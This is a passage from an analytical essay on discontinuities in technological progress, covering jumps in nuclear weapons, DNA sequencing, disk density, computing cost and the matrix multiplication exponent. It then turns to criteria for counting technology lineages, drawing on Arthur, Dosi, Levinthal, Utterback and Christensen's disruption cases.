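Effort had also risen, but in a planned way. In 2004, when a draft genome by the Sanger method took 100 machines three to four months and cost about $10 million, NHGRI began giving grants to develop cheaper sequencing. Its first goal was to bring the cost down to $100,000 in five years, which meant a cut of about 60 per cent a year, a slope ratio of just over 2 against the Sanger trend. The cost fell below $100,000 in the second half of 2009, about on schedule, so it is hard to call the speed-up a surprise.

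We can't tell how much of the speedup came from the money and how much from the new method, because we don't know how much faster Sanger sequencing would have improved with the same grants. The money seems mostly to have helped the new method arrive sooner. Sequencing was already an expensive and competitive field before 2004, after more than a decade of the Human Genome Project, yet its pace of improvement still increased fourfold.

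Farmer and Lafond estimated that sequencing's typical yearly deviation from the trend was as large as a typical year's progress, but their data include this period. A break in the trend inflates the measured noise, which makes the break look less like one. By their estimates, a fall from $7 million to $750,000 in a year is only about 1.7 typical deviations larger than the average yearly fall.

### Magnetic disks

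A hard disk stores data as magnetised patches on a spinning platter, and the usual measure of progress is areal density, the number of bits per square inch. The first disk drive, which IBM sold in 1956, held about 2,000 bits per square inch. By the mid-2010s the best drives held about a trillion, so density had grown by an average of around 40 per cent a year for almost sixty years.

Growth varied widely around that average. Density grew by about 25 per cent a year in the 1980s, by about 60 per cent a year from 1991 and by about 100 per cent a year from 1997 until the early 2000s. Growth then slowed, and between 2011 and 2014 it was 5 to 10 per cent a year.

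The slope ratio relative to the 1980s was about 2.1 after 1991 and about 3.1 after 1997. At the old rate of 25 per cent a year, density took about three years to double, so no single year put disks more than about two years ahead of the old trend. But the gains accumulated, and by 2003 density had risen about a thousandfold in 12 years. That would have taken 31 years at the old rate, so disks were 19 years ahead of the 1980s trend.

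Disks improved unusually slowly in the 1980s, so that decade may be the wrong baseline. In the fastest period, the rate of improvement was only about twice the long-run rate of 40 per cent a year. The slowdown afterwards also cancelled much of the gain, so the speed-up can't be seen from the figures for 1956 and 2014 alone.

Much of the speed-up came from the part that reads the disk. Older drives used a coil in which each passing magnetic patch produced a small current, which weakened as the patches shrank. In the early 1990s IBM began using a sensor whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The physicists Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg had independently discovered a much stronger version of this effect, giant magnetoresistance, in 1988, and IBM used it in a drive in 1997. The rest of the disk stayed the same in principle. This resembles the case in McNerney and colleagues'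 model where one component limits improvement of the whole, except that the other parts, such as the magnetic coating and the decoding electronics, also had to keep improving.

The later slowdown had a physical cause. Each bit is stored in a group of magnetic grains, and if the grains become too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetism and erase the data. Manufacturers got around this for a while in the mid-2000s by making the magnetism point into the platter instead of along it.

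A rise in effort probably doesn't explain the speed-up. If density rises as a power of total effort, the growth rate of effort would have had to triple and stay that high for years. Sales of drives grew several-fold in the 1990s, and research budgets presumably followed, but sales had grown at least as quickly in the 1980s, when personal computers were new, without the same result. So disks are a fairly good example of a new component roughly tripling the rate of progress in an established, competitive industry, but a poor example of a jump.

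### Computing since the nineteenth century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, contains the longest series on the cost of computing. The series runs from clerks working by hand, through mechanical calculators and punched-card machines, to modern computers. It measures how much calculation a fixed amount of money could buy, adjusted for inflation. The biggest change comes around the Second World War.

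An earlier version of the study, from 2001, estimated that computing power improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2.3 per cent a year. From 1940 to 2001, it improved by an average of 55 per cent a year. The slope ratio is about 19, by far the largest among the cases here.

As with book production, a change of slope this large counts as a jump by itself. Even with yearly data and no sudden leap, the first year of the new trend would be an 18-year jump.

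Later changes of technology had much less effect. From the late 1950s, engineers replaced valves, the glass tubes that switched currents in the first electronic computers, with transistors, and then put many transistors on one chip. These devices work on quite different principles, but Nordhaus's rate of progress hardly changed around 1959, when engineers invented the MOSFET. By then governments and companies were spending heavily on computers, so this is roughly what we would expect from the crowded-field argument. It is hard to see why a new kind of switch would disturb the curve in 1945 but not in 1960 unless the state of the field beforehand mattered.

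Before the war, relatively few people were trying to calculate at high speed, although radio and telephone engineers had used valves for decades. During the war, armies needed calculations quickly and could pay for them. The US Army, for example, funded ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 valves, to work out the paths of artillery shells. Some of the jump may therefore have been possible earlier if someone had paid for it, as with the Paris Gun.

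But a burst of wartime spending can't explain sixty years of growth at 55 per cent. Under the typical power law, in which cost falls 20 per cent with every doubling of total effort, total effort would have had to grow almost fourfold every year for the whole period. The more likely explanation is that electronic switches could be improved for much longer than gears and relays could, particularly by making them smaller. The war probably affected when the break came and how abrupt it was. If extra spending produced even half of the first year's gain, the remaining jump was less than ten years' worth of progress.

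### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The last case is matrix multiplication, an area of mathematics, so its performance curve is a list of proofs. Matrices are rectangular grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly for graphics, neural networks and many other tasks. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns by the method taught in schools takes about n³ operations. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The saving compounds because a big matrix can be cut into four smaller ones, and those cut again. Each time *n* doubles, the work grows by a factor of seven, so the total is about n^2.81 operations.

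The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices can approach. It can't be less than 2, since the answer has n² entries. The best known upper bound fell quickly at first, then barely moved.

| Date of record | Best exponent | Average gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.021 |
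| 2026, before October | 2.3712 | 0.00012 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | A gain of 0.121 within the year |

François Le Gall, who once held the record, told Quanta Magazine in *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to get. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4 (2.25), along with hundreds of other results from an unreleased AI model.

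At the rate since 1990, a gain of 0.121 would have taken about 1,000 years. If the trend starts in 1969, with Strassen, the average rate is much higher and the same gain would have taken only about 16 years. Measuring progress as the percentage by which each record shrinks the gap between the exponent and 2 gives about 1,200 years from 1990, or 29 from 1969. The 1990 start seems better because the slow trend had lasted 36 years and anyone forecasting the next record would have used it. All four figures exceed the ten-year threshold.

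There is no slope ratio because progress on this measure, the matrix multiplication exponent, is over. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised that anyone could prove the exponent was above 2 than by the number itself.

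The jump in the exponent has made no difference to computers so far. Even the methods of 1990 are only worthwhile for grids too large for any real machine, and programmers who want something faster than the school method use Strassen's. OpenAI's original proof doesn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit one that reaches the same exponent with whole-number arithmetic, but the exponent describes what happens as grids grow without limit, and doesn't show how much computation an algorithm needs at ordinary sizes. In AI Impacts' terms the exponent is a feature, and it is further from what users want than the height of a building is.

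*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) makes it fairly clear why progress stalled. Strassen had found a small calculation that produces *q* numbers, each the sum of two products. Normally that takes 2*q* multiplications, but *q* + 1 are enough to approximate the numbers as closely as we like. The two sets of products look like parts of a single larger matrix multiplication. If mathematicians could treat them that way, they could do a large matrix multiplication with very few multiplications.

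The parts don't fit together, because the same label counts rows in one set and columns in the other. In 1986 Strassen got around this with what he called the laser method, which discards enough of the parts that the rest no longer interfere, and he obtained a bound of 2.479. Coppersmith and Winograd improved the method and applied it to a different starting calculation, and every record from 1990 until October 2026 came from refining that approach. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall proved that even a broad generalisation of it cannot give a bound below 2.3078.

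OpenAI's proof keeps parts of the calculation that older techniques discard. The older techniques keep at most one block of the calculation for each variable that the blocks share, while the new one keeps them all but makes the whole calculation five times as large (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). Repeating the calculation many times makes this fixed increase negligible. Li applies this idea alone to Strassen's calculation from the 1980s, and the bound drops from 2.479 to 2.322, which is already better than four decades of work on the laser method had achieved. OpenAI reached 2.25 by starting from the multiplication of polynomials instead. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) has since given a simpler version of the proof that works in every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

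Li's proof of the key step is only about a page long and uses a lopsided form of Strassen's own method. Someone could perhaps have found it decades ago, but not many people were looking. Li counts nine papers in the line of improvements after 1990, and only about ten people wrote the eight that came out before 2026. As Christiano's argument would suggest, a field that small can easily miss a big idea. More people surely tried, though, because the problem was famous and failed attempts don't get published.

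The AI's effort is harder to estimate. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even at $1,000 for each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be $4 million. The matrix result took three successive papers, so it may well have cost more than average, but there's no reason to think it was expensive compared with the salaries of ten mathematicians.

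If effort means money spent on this problem, it hardly rose, which leaves the whole jump unexplained. If it means the amount of skilled work, it may have risen enormously, because research had become so much cheaper. The cost of building the model should also count, but OpenAI did not build it to multiply matrices, and I don't think there is a correct way to divide that cost among 4,000 problems.

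Matrix multiplication is also a selected example, on the list because it is one of the successes and has a long series of records. The model produced results on about 9 per cent of the problems, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63 per cent of those as full solutions. But hundreds of problems advanced on the same day from a shared cause, a new way of doing research, so averaging over many small fields wouldn't smooth out the jump.

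### How many jumps are left

The table compares the five cases. The jump is the largest gain within about a year, measured against the trend before it.

| Case | Before | After | Slope ratio | Jump | Main causes | Still a jump after allowing for effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, power for weight | Fourfold in about 1,000 years | About 2,250-fold at once | Not measured | About 7,000 years | New source of energy; critical mass; sudden spending | Yes |
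| DNA sequencing, cost | Down 35% a year | Down 80% a year until 2012, then 23% | 3.8, then 0.6 | About 4 years | New method, which grants helped along | No, and not one before |
| Disk density | Up 25% a year | Up 60%, then 100%, later 5–10% | 2.1, then 3.1, later about 0.3 | About 2 years | New sensor for reading | No, and not one before |
| Computing, cost | Improving 2.3% a year | Improving 55% a year | 19 | About 18 years | Electronic switches; wartime demand | Unclear |
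| Matrix multiplication, exponent | Down 0.00012 a year | Limit reached | None | About 1,000 years (16 if the trend starts in 1969) | New proof technique; AI researchers | Can't tell |

Three of the five technologies pass the ten-year threshold before adjusting for effort. After adjusting, only nuclear weapons clearly pass, and only on power per kilogram, since the cost of an explosion did not jump. Computing might also pass, depending on how much of the first few years we attribute to the war. Matrix multiplication passes if we count only money, but so few people were working on it that it is weak evidence about heavily funded fields.

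Explosives and calculating machines also jumped without years of heavy spending on the measure that jumped. Sequencing and disks did have years of such spending, and neither jumped, but their rates of improvement roughly tripled or quadrupled for several years. In these cases heavy investment went with small jumps but not with a steady rate of improvement.

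## When two technologies belong to different lineages

The sensor that IBM put into disk drives in the 1990s shows why lineages are hard to count. It worked on a different principle from the coil it replaced, so a historian of reading heads would record a new lineage, but a historian of disk drives would not, because the drives still used the same spinning magnetic platter. We need a rule for such cases before we can ask how often a replacement comes from a different lineage. Scholars have compared technologies by their working principles, by the problems and methods their engineers share, by the earlier objects they came from, and by similarities in product data.

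### Four criteria

In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) defines a technology's *base principle* as the idea of using some physical or other effect for a purpose. For example, radio waves bounce off metal, and radar's base principle is to use the echoes to find aircraft. Arthur calls a technology radically new if its base principle differs from those people used before for the same purpose. Radar was new in this sense because in the early 1930s people detected distant aircraft by listening for them. James Watt's steam engine was not, because it only added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's design. Arthur notes that such an improvement can still matter more economically than a pure invention. He also accepts that people can often dispute whether a principle is new to a purpose.

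In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), Giovanni Dosi compared technologies to scientific fields. Scientists in a field share a paradigm, a common view of which problems matter and how to solve them, and Dosi thought engineers did too. In *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (2009), Dosi and Nelson say a paradigm includes engineers' practices, their understanding of why those practices work, and their habits of looking for improvements. Chip engineers look for ways to make circuits smaller, for example, while drug researchers look for molecules that fit particular receptors in the body. Products in the same paradigm can have different designs, as when two drugs for the same disease have completely different structures.

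Paradigms are a risky basis for comparing lineage with pace. In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) expect technical change to follow a regular path within a paradigm, and to break from that path when the underlying knowledge changes radically. We can test this only if we identify the paradigms without looking at the performance curve. If we infer a new paradigm from a bend in the curve, every bend will seem to confirm that a new lineage brings a change of pace.

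The historian George Basalla argued in 1988 that every new object descends from earlier objects. Whitney's cotton gin, for instance, had a predecessor in an old Indian device that squeezed the seeds out of cotton between two rollers. By this criterion, two technologies belong to different lineages if they descend from different objects. Arthur objects that evolution by variation and selection explains improvements but not radical inventions, since radar did not come from random changes to the radio circuits of the 1930s. But a technology can have ancestors even if its inventors worked deliberately. British radar depended on the cavity magnetron, a source of powerful microwaves. Arthur describes how John Randall and Harry Boot designed it by combining the strengths of two existing devices. In his summary of his later book, *The Nature of Technology*, he says that all technologies descend from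 earlier ones.

More recently, researchers have tried to trace descent from data. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Evolutionary Pattern of Mobile Products*, built a family tree of 10,213 mobile products launched between 1995 and 2019, using 50 technical features of each. The tree shows the arrival of the smartphone and the rise of Chinese manufacturers. A related study of Korean phones, *Model for identifying firm's product innovation dynamics*, sorts the models by launch date and links a later phone to an earlier one if their similarity score meets a cut-off of 0.55. The researchers chose this cut-off partly by looking at how many separate groups it produced and how many phones it left out. The number of families in such a tree therefore depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

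These trees also measure resemblance, which can differ from descent. *Innovation as Evolution*, an earlier family tree of mobile phones, infers ancestry from shared features, as biologists do, with the caveat that technological evolution is different. An animal can inherit only from its parents, but a phone designer can copy features from a competitor's phone or from a camera. An LED bulb has the same screw fitting, shape, colour and brightness as the filament bulb it replaces, so a tree built from those features would make the filament bulb its parent. The LED bulb actually came from semiconductor devices, which would not appear in a database of light bulbs.

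### The turbojet, the transistor and the LED

By the 1920s, aircraft designers knew that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. But piston engines struggled to get enough oxygen there, even with superchargers (compressors that force extra air into the cylinders), and propellers had less air to push against. Propellers also lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. Despite these problems, aircraft with piston engines kept raising the speed record until 1939, when it reached 755 kilometres an hour.

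The historian Edward Constant called this kind of situation a *presumptive anomaly*. The existing technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under conditions engineers expect to reach, or that something radically different would do much better. This helps explain why people start work on a new lineage while the old one is still improving. It also means the performance curve may show no sign of the problem, because the evidence for it comes from theory.

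Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, was looking for an alternative in 1929. According to Arthur, he considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine that drove a propeller, and a ducted fan powered by a piston engine. He had borrowed all of these ideas from technologies with other purposes. He then thought of replacing the piston engine in the last scheme with a turbine, and the result was the turbojet. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The textbook chapter *Turbojet Engines* explains that the fuel burns continuously at almost constant pressure, unlike in a piston engine, where it burns in separate bursts.

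The ancestry of the turbojet is mostly separate from that of the piston engine. *Aerospace Propulsion* (2015) traces it through Aegidius Elling, who built the first successful gas turbine, to Whittle's patent of 1930 and the first jet aircraft, which flew in 1939 with an engine by the German physicist Hans von Ohain. Turbines had an even longer history in power stations and ships. But the turbojet inherited one important part from piston-engine technology. Whittle's engine used a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards from a spinning wheel. Aircraft engineers already used this type of compressor in superchargers, although Whittle needed much more compression than those provided.

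The transistor is a clearer case. A valve controls a current of electrons flowing from heated metal through a vacuum, while a transistor controls a current inside a solid crystal. The valve descended from the light bulb, after engineers noticed that a current could cross the vacuum inside one. The transistor, which researchers at Bell Labs demonstrated in 1947, came out of work on the crystals that detected signals in early radio receivers and, in improved form, in wartime radar sets. Transistors also required different knowledge, because their makers had to understand the physics of solids and work with very pure materials. But circuit designers could still use much of what they knew about amplifiers and switches.

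LEDs also go back to those crystals. In 1907 Henry Round, a British radio engineer experimenting with crystal detectors, reported that one of them glowed when a current passed through it. A filament gives off light because it is hot, and it loses most of its energy as heat. In an LED, electrons release energy as light when they drop to a lower energy level in a semiconductor, so the device doesn't need to be hot. Every criterion except resemblance gives the same result in this case.

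### Growing up in another use

Each of these challengers had a history before it competed with the incumbent. *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) offers a general explanation drawn from biology. Some palaeontologists think that new species often form quickly in small, isolated populations and then spread back into the territory of their ancestors. Fossils in most places would then show one species suddenly replacing another, because the new one had evolved somewhere else.

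Levinthal argues that the critical event in technology is also a kind of *speciation*, in which people apply an existing technology to a new use. The device may hardly change at first. But the new users judge it by different criteria and may have much more or less money to spend on it, so it develops into a new form. It may then become good enough to enter other markets and replace the technologies there.

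His example is wireless communication. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz built a spark transmitter and a detector to test whether electromagnetic waves existed, and they only had to work across a laboratory. Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment to send messages, and found customers in shipping because cables could not reach moving ships. Distance now mattered most. Sending speech then required a continuous wave instead of bursts from a spark, so engineers turned to new transmitters and valves. Mobile phones eventually brought wireless to ordinary conversation, and many households gave up their landlines. To a landline company this was a revolution, but wireless engineers had been working towards it for about a century.

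The valve made a similar move, from radio to computing. Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, describes how the triode, a valve with three electrical contacts, was first used in radio transmitters and receivers. In a slightly different circuit it could act as a switch, and many switches together could do logic and arithmetic. When wartime demand for fast calculation arrived, electronic computing started with a component that radio engineers had been improving for decades. Levinthal's account would lead us to expect the sharp change in the cost of computing around the Second World War.

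Transistors and LEDs also found undemanding or unusual customers first. Transistors went into hearing aids in the early 1950s, when they were still expensive, because their small size and low power consumption justified the price. In the 1960s, LEDs were far too dim to light a room but bright enough for indicator lamps.

The account fits the turbojet less well. Gas turbines already existed for other purposes, but Whittle designed the turbojet for aircraft from the start, so it did not develop in another market first. The atomic bomb had no earlier use either. Levinthal also relies on a single history, which illustrates how a technology can develop unnoticed but does not show how common this is.

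### The problem of grain

Whether two technologies share a lineage depends on how far back we look and how closely we compare them. Dosi and Nelson give "the internal combustion engine paradigm" as an example of a paradigm in their narrow sense. That label puts the turbojet and the piston engine together, because the turbojet is a gas turbine, which engineers class as an internal combustion engine since fuel burns inside it. Dosi and Nelson distinguish this sense from the broader "techno-economic paradigm" of Carlota Perez and Christopher Freeman, which covers a constellation of technologies, such as those built on electricity, and could also put valves and transistors together.

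Whether two technologies share a working principle also depends on the level of description. A propeller and a jet both move an aircraft forwards by pushing air backwards, so at that level they work alike. But Arthur points out that each part of a technology is itself a technology with its own principle. A change to a jet engine's cooling systems, seals or adjustable vanes could therefore count as a new principle if we were studying that part. Dates of origin don't settle the matter either. *Novelty, Invention, Change* argues that they usually can't be fixed precisely, because most technologies have changed beyond recognition since they emerged.

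The number of lineage changes we count can vary widely depending on how broadly we define a lineage. Five kinds of electric bulb appeared in this order: carbon filament, tungsten filament, halogen, compact fluorescent and LED. If a new material or filling gas makes a new lineage, all four transitions are changes of lineage. If only a new way of making light counts, there are two changes, because the first three bulbs all contain a hot filament. If every electric lamp belongs to one lineage, there are none. Scott Alexander's family tree of AI methods raises the same difficulty.

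### A rule for counting

A usable rule has to fix the grain before anyone looks at the cases. It can start with the purpose and the incumbent, since a technology is only ever of a different lineage from something else. Then we look at what Arthur calls the main assembly, the part of the technology that carries out its base principle, and ignore supporting parts such as the fitting of a bulb. From here on, a challenger belongs to a *different lineage* if it meets two conditions:

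1. Its main assembly does the job by a different working principle from the incumbent's.
2. Its makers did not develop that assembly mainly by modifying the incumbent's.

Two technologies belong to the same lineage if they share a working principle. If the principles differ but the makers developed the new technology largely by modifying the incumbent, the case is mixed.

The description of the principle should be detailed enough to explain the incumbent's limits. "Pushes air backwards" is too general because it does not explain why propellers work poorly near the speed of sound. "Glows because it is hot" explains why filament bulbs waste most of their energy, and it applies to carbon, tungsten and halogen bulbs alike. By this standard, the list of bulbs contains two changes of principle. The second condition concerns only whether the challenger came from the incumbent, so a shared older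 ancestor does not matter.

Paradigms and product trees can still help with doubtful cases. A paradigm indicates where the makers got their knowledge, and a tree can suggest which products to compare. Neither is a good basis for the count, because identifying a paradigm can depend on the curve and a tree can show imitation as descent.

| Challenger and incumbent | Different working principle? | Main assembly developed from the incumbent's? | Result |
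|---|---|---|---|
| Turbojet, piston engine and propeller | Yes | No, though it borrowed a type of compressor | Different lineage |
| Transistor, valve | Yes | No | Different lineage |
| LED, filament lamp | Yes | No | Different lineage |
| MOSFET, earlier transistors | Yes | Largely: the same silicon and many of the same methods | Mixed |
| Short-read DNA sequencing, Sanger sequencing | Yes | Partly: both copy DNA with chemically altered bases | Mixed |
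| Watt's steam engine, Newcomen's | No | Yes | Same lineage |
| Disk drive with IBM's sensor, earlier drives | No | Yes | Same lineage |

Some cases are mixed. The MOSFET controls current with the electric field from an insulated contact, while the earlier bipolar transistor uses a small current to control a larger one, but both came out of the same research on semiconductors. Short-read sequencing also works on a different principle from Sanger's method, but its most widely used form stops the copying after each base with a removable chemical block closely related to the permanent ones Sanger used. Two careful people could classify these cases differently, so a count of lineage changes should include totals with and without them.

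### New firms and new markets

Dosi thought that new paradigms often emerge through new companies, which may be why people tend to treat an established firm's defeat as a change of technology. But either can happen without the other. AT&T's telephone network relied heavily on valves, yet its own Bell Labs invented the transistor, which replaced them. In 1962, Nick Holonyak made the first practical visible-light LED at General Electric, one of the largest makers of filament lamps. Conversely, in Clayton Christensen's history of disk drives, new firms repeatedly beat established ones with drives that stored data on the same kind of magnetic disk.

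Product trees provide more evidence that lineages cross company boundaries. *Small but not least changes* (2024) notes that features spread between brands, and even between product categories, so a lineage need not belong to one company. *Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks* (2024) converts each product's technical features into a kind of genetic code, and gives the same code to phones that Asus, Lenovo, Meizu and Samsung sold in 2020.

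A technology can enter a new market without changing lineage. The triode was the same device when engineers moved it from radios to computers, but it now had different incumbents to be compared with. These were the gears and relays that had done calculations before, which belonged to a different lineage from the triode.

The history of the ARM processor separates all three. Garnsey and Ferriani's *Speciation through Entrepreneurial Spin-off* describes how the British computer company Acorn designed the processor in the 1980s because it was unhappy with what its suppliers offered. Taking the design into new markets required a separate joint venture with a new business model, licensing designs to other companies instead of selling chips. ARM designs became standard in mobile phones, where low power consumption mattered more than it had in desktop computers. In 2020 Apple began replacing the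 Intel processors in its Mac computers with chips based on ARM's architecture, so the technology returned to the desktop much as Levinthal would predict. By then ARM had a new firm, business model and main market, but the Macs' lineage had not changed under the rule above, because they had gone from one silicon microprocessor to another.

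## How often the replacement comes from another lineage

The *lineage share* is the proportion of replacements in which the challenger came from a different lineage. The *replacement rate* is how often challengers replace incumbents in a given period. Suppose we followed 100 technologies for fifty years, and challengers replaced 20 of them, 15 times from a different lineage. The lineage share would be 75 per cent, but an incumbent's chance of being replaced by a different lineage during those fifty years would be only 15 per cent. Someone who had read only histories of the 20 replacements could easily mistake the 75 per cent for that chance.

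Most researchers began with a list of replacements, which leaves out the incumbent technologies that survived. Their work can help us estimate what share of replacements came from another lineage, but not how often incumbents are replaced. Even for that share, the evidence is indirect, because most of them counted new firms or new skills instead of new working principles.

### Studies that start from replacements

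In 1976 Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel published a study of seven industries that faced a threatening new technology. Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, lists the challengers as diesel locomotives, transistors, ballpoint pens, electric razors, nuclear boilers, jet engines and synthetic leather. All seven belong to a different lineage from the incumbent under the rule. But Cooper and Schendel studied threats, which typically began outside the industry, so a high share from other lineages was almost guaranteed.

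They described a typical sequence in which the new technology starts out crude and expensive, spreads from one part of the market to another, and passes the old one in sales within 5 to 14 years. Not all seven challengers got that far. Many people still shave with blades, fossil fuels still generate far more of the world's electricity than nuclear reactors do, and natural leather remains common. Only the locomotives, transistors, pens and jet engines clearly displaced the older technology, so even in a list of serious threats, perhaps four in seven succeeded.

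Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's 1986 study of airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers asked whether each major technical change built on established firms' skills or made those skills useless. They expected changes that destroyed skills to bring in new firms, and changes that built on skills to strengthen existing ones. The evidence supported these expectations, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, although they found no skill-destroying change among the airlines.

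Yet airlines had switched from piston engines to jets during the decades studied. This was a change of lineage, but airlines could still use most of their knowledge about running routes and filling seats. The switch was a disaster for the makers of piston engines, so Utterback lists the jet engine as skill-destroying. He points out that we always have to ask whose skills a change destroys.

Anderson and Tushman's 1990 follow-up covered cement, glass and minicomputers, in some cases from the 1880s to 1980. They found that an industry usually settled on a single standard design after a major change, and that the first version of the new technology never became that standard. Both studies counted a change only if the advance was so large that the old technology could not be improved enough to compete. This excludes gradual replacements, so the studies can't show how often a new lineage takes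 over gradually.

Utterback combined these cases with others into a list of 46 radical changes, from the rotary cement kiln to optical fibre. Outsiders introduced 27 of them. Established firms introduced 12 by one of his counts and 14 by another, and he could not classify the rest. Outsiders introduced 23 of the 29 changes that destroyed skills, but only 4 of the 17 that built on them. Utterback concluded that established firms do better when a change uses their skills, replaces an existing product without expanding the market, and involves a uniform material such as glass rather than a product assembled from parts. These three conditions separated the extreme cases perfectly, but he found it hard to imagine that they would do so in a larger and more representative sample.

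### New lineages in Utterback's list

Utterback did not count lineages, but in the table we apply the rule to the 21 changes in assembled products on his list. The other 25 are mostly industrial processes and are harder to sort, although several, such as Thomas Edison's longer rotary kiln, are plainly modifications of the incumbent.

| Lineage under the rule | Changes | From outsiders | From established firms | Source unclear |
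|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed or doubtful | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Same | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The ten replacements from a different lineage are diesel locomotives, ballpoint pens, jet engines, electric lamps (against gas), transistors, electronic calculators, tufted carpet, nuclear boilers, fluorescent lamps and semiconductor memory. The eight from the same lineage include radial tyres, all-steel car bodies and electric typewriters, which still struck the paper with metal type. Refrigerators are a mixed case because they worked on a different principle from iceboxes, but the ice factories that supplied iceboxes already used similar cooling machinery.

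The lineage share in this sample is therefore 48 per cent, or 62 per cent if we include the doubtful cases. Another person might classify two or three cases differently, and the list includes changes, such as nuclear boilers, that never displaced the incumbent. Still, about half seems a reasonable estimate of the lineage share among changes that business historians consider radical.

Outsiders brought most of the changes in both groups, so the arrival of a new firm is weak evidence about lineage. The boundaries of an industry are also debatable. Utterback counts the transistor as an outsider's invention, although it came from a telephone company that depended on valves.

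### Disk drives and flash memory

Disk drives show that an industry's leading firms can change without a change of technology. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made them the central example of his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's disk operation had failed or been taken over by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry in those years, and 109 of them failed.

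Christensen attributed many of these failures to changes in disk size. Makers of 14-inch drives sold to mainframe customers, who wanted more capacity. The first 8-inch drives held too little for those customers but suited minicomputers. The same thing happened with 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers and 3.5-inch drives for portable ones. Each smaller size then improved until it could take over the larger size's customers. New firms led most of these changes, using existing parts.

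The established firms had enough money and technical ability. Utterback reports that IBM spent $300 million and Digital Equipment $200 million developing thin-film heads, an improved component for reading and writing disks. But they hesitated to spend a few million dollars on a smaller drive because their existing customers did not want one.

Leading disk-drive makers lost their position three times between the 14-inch and the 3.5-inch drive, but the product's lineage stayed the same, so none of these changes counts as a replacement by another lineage.

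A much finer count would include new lineages inside the drive. Park and Magee looked for breaks in knowledge in networks of patents, where each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. Their best measure gives a high score to a patent that joins separate lines of earlier work and whose contribution persists in later patents. In simulated networks, this measure ranked an artificial breakthrough among the top three patents at least 96 per cent of the time. In magnetic storage, it identified the patents behind the giant magnetoresistance sensor. But Park and Magee regard every patent as a break of some size, so the number of lineages found this way depends on how large a break must be to count as a new lineage.

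The change of lineage came with flash memory, which Toshiba engineers developed in the 1980s. A flash chip stores data as electric charge inside transistors, so it has no moving parts. It descends from the transistor and earlier memory chips. Flash first sold well in cameras, portable music players and phones, where small size and resistance to knocks were worth a high price per byte. As it became cheaper, it replaced disks in laptops, and by about 2020 manufacturers were shipping more flash drives than disk drives.

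Even so, flash has displaced magnetic disks only in personal storage, not in bulk storage. Large data centres still keep most of their data on disks because a terabyte costs much less that way. The change of lineage didn't destroy all the established firms either. In 2016 Western Digital, one of the largest makers of disk drives, bought SanDisk, one of the largest makers of flash.

### A check of Christensen's 77 cases

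Christensen generalised his theory of *disruptive innovation* from disk drives. He argued that established firms keep improving their products until they offer more than most customers need. A simpler product, which these firms could have made but neglected, then improves enough to take their customers. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked this account against 77 examples from Christensen's first two books by surveying and interviewing about 80 experts on those examples.

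King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, reports that only 7 of the 77 cases, or 9 per cent, matched all the theory's premises and its prediction. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives counts for two of the premises: the established firms had been improving their products in 53 cases, but had improved them beyond what customers needed in only 17. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, a disruptive newcomer did not displace the leading firms.

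The last figure is the most relevant to the replacement rate. Christensen had chosen these cases as examples of disruption, yet in about two out of five of them the leading firms did not lose a substantial share of their market. But the check was of firms' market share, not of whether one technology replaced another, and many of the cases involve no new lineage, such as community colleges, fast food and the low-cost airline Southwest, which flew the same kind of aircraft as its rivals.

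The magazine that published the check later printed replies to it in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than the four elements tested, that more than 40 earlier articles had tested it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, also disagreed with the conclusions. Ezra Zuckerman asked whether both sides had overlooked what matters most in the theory.

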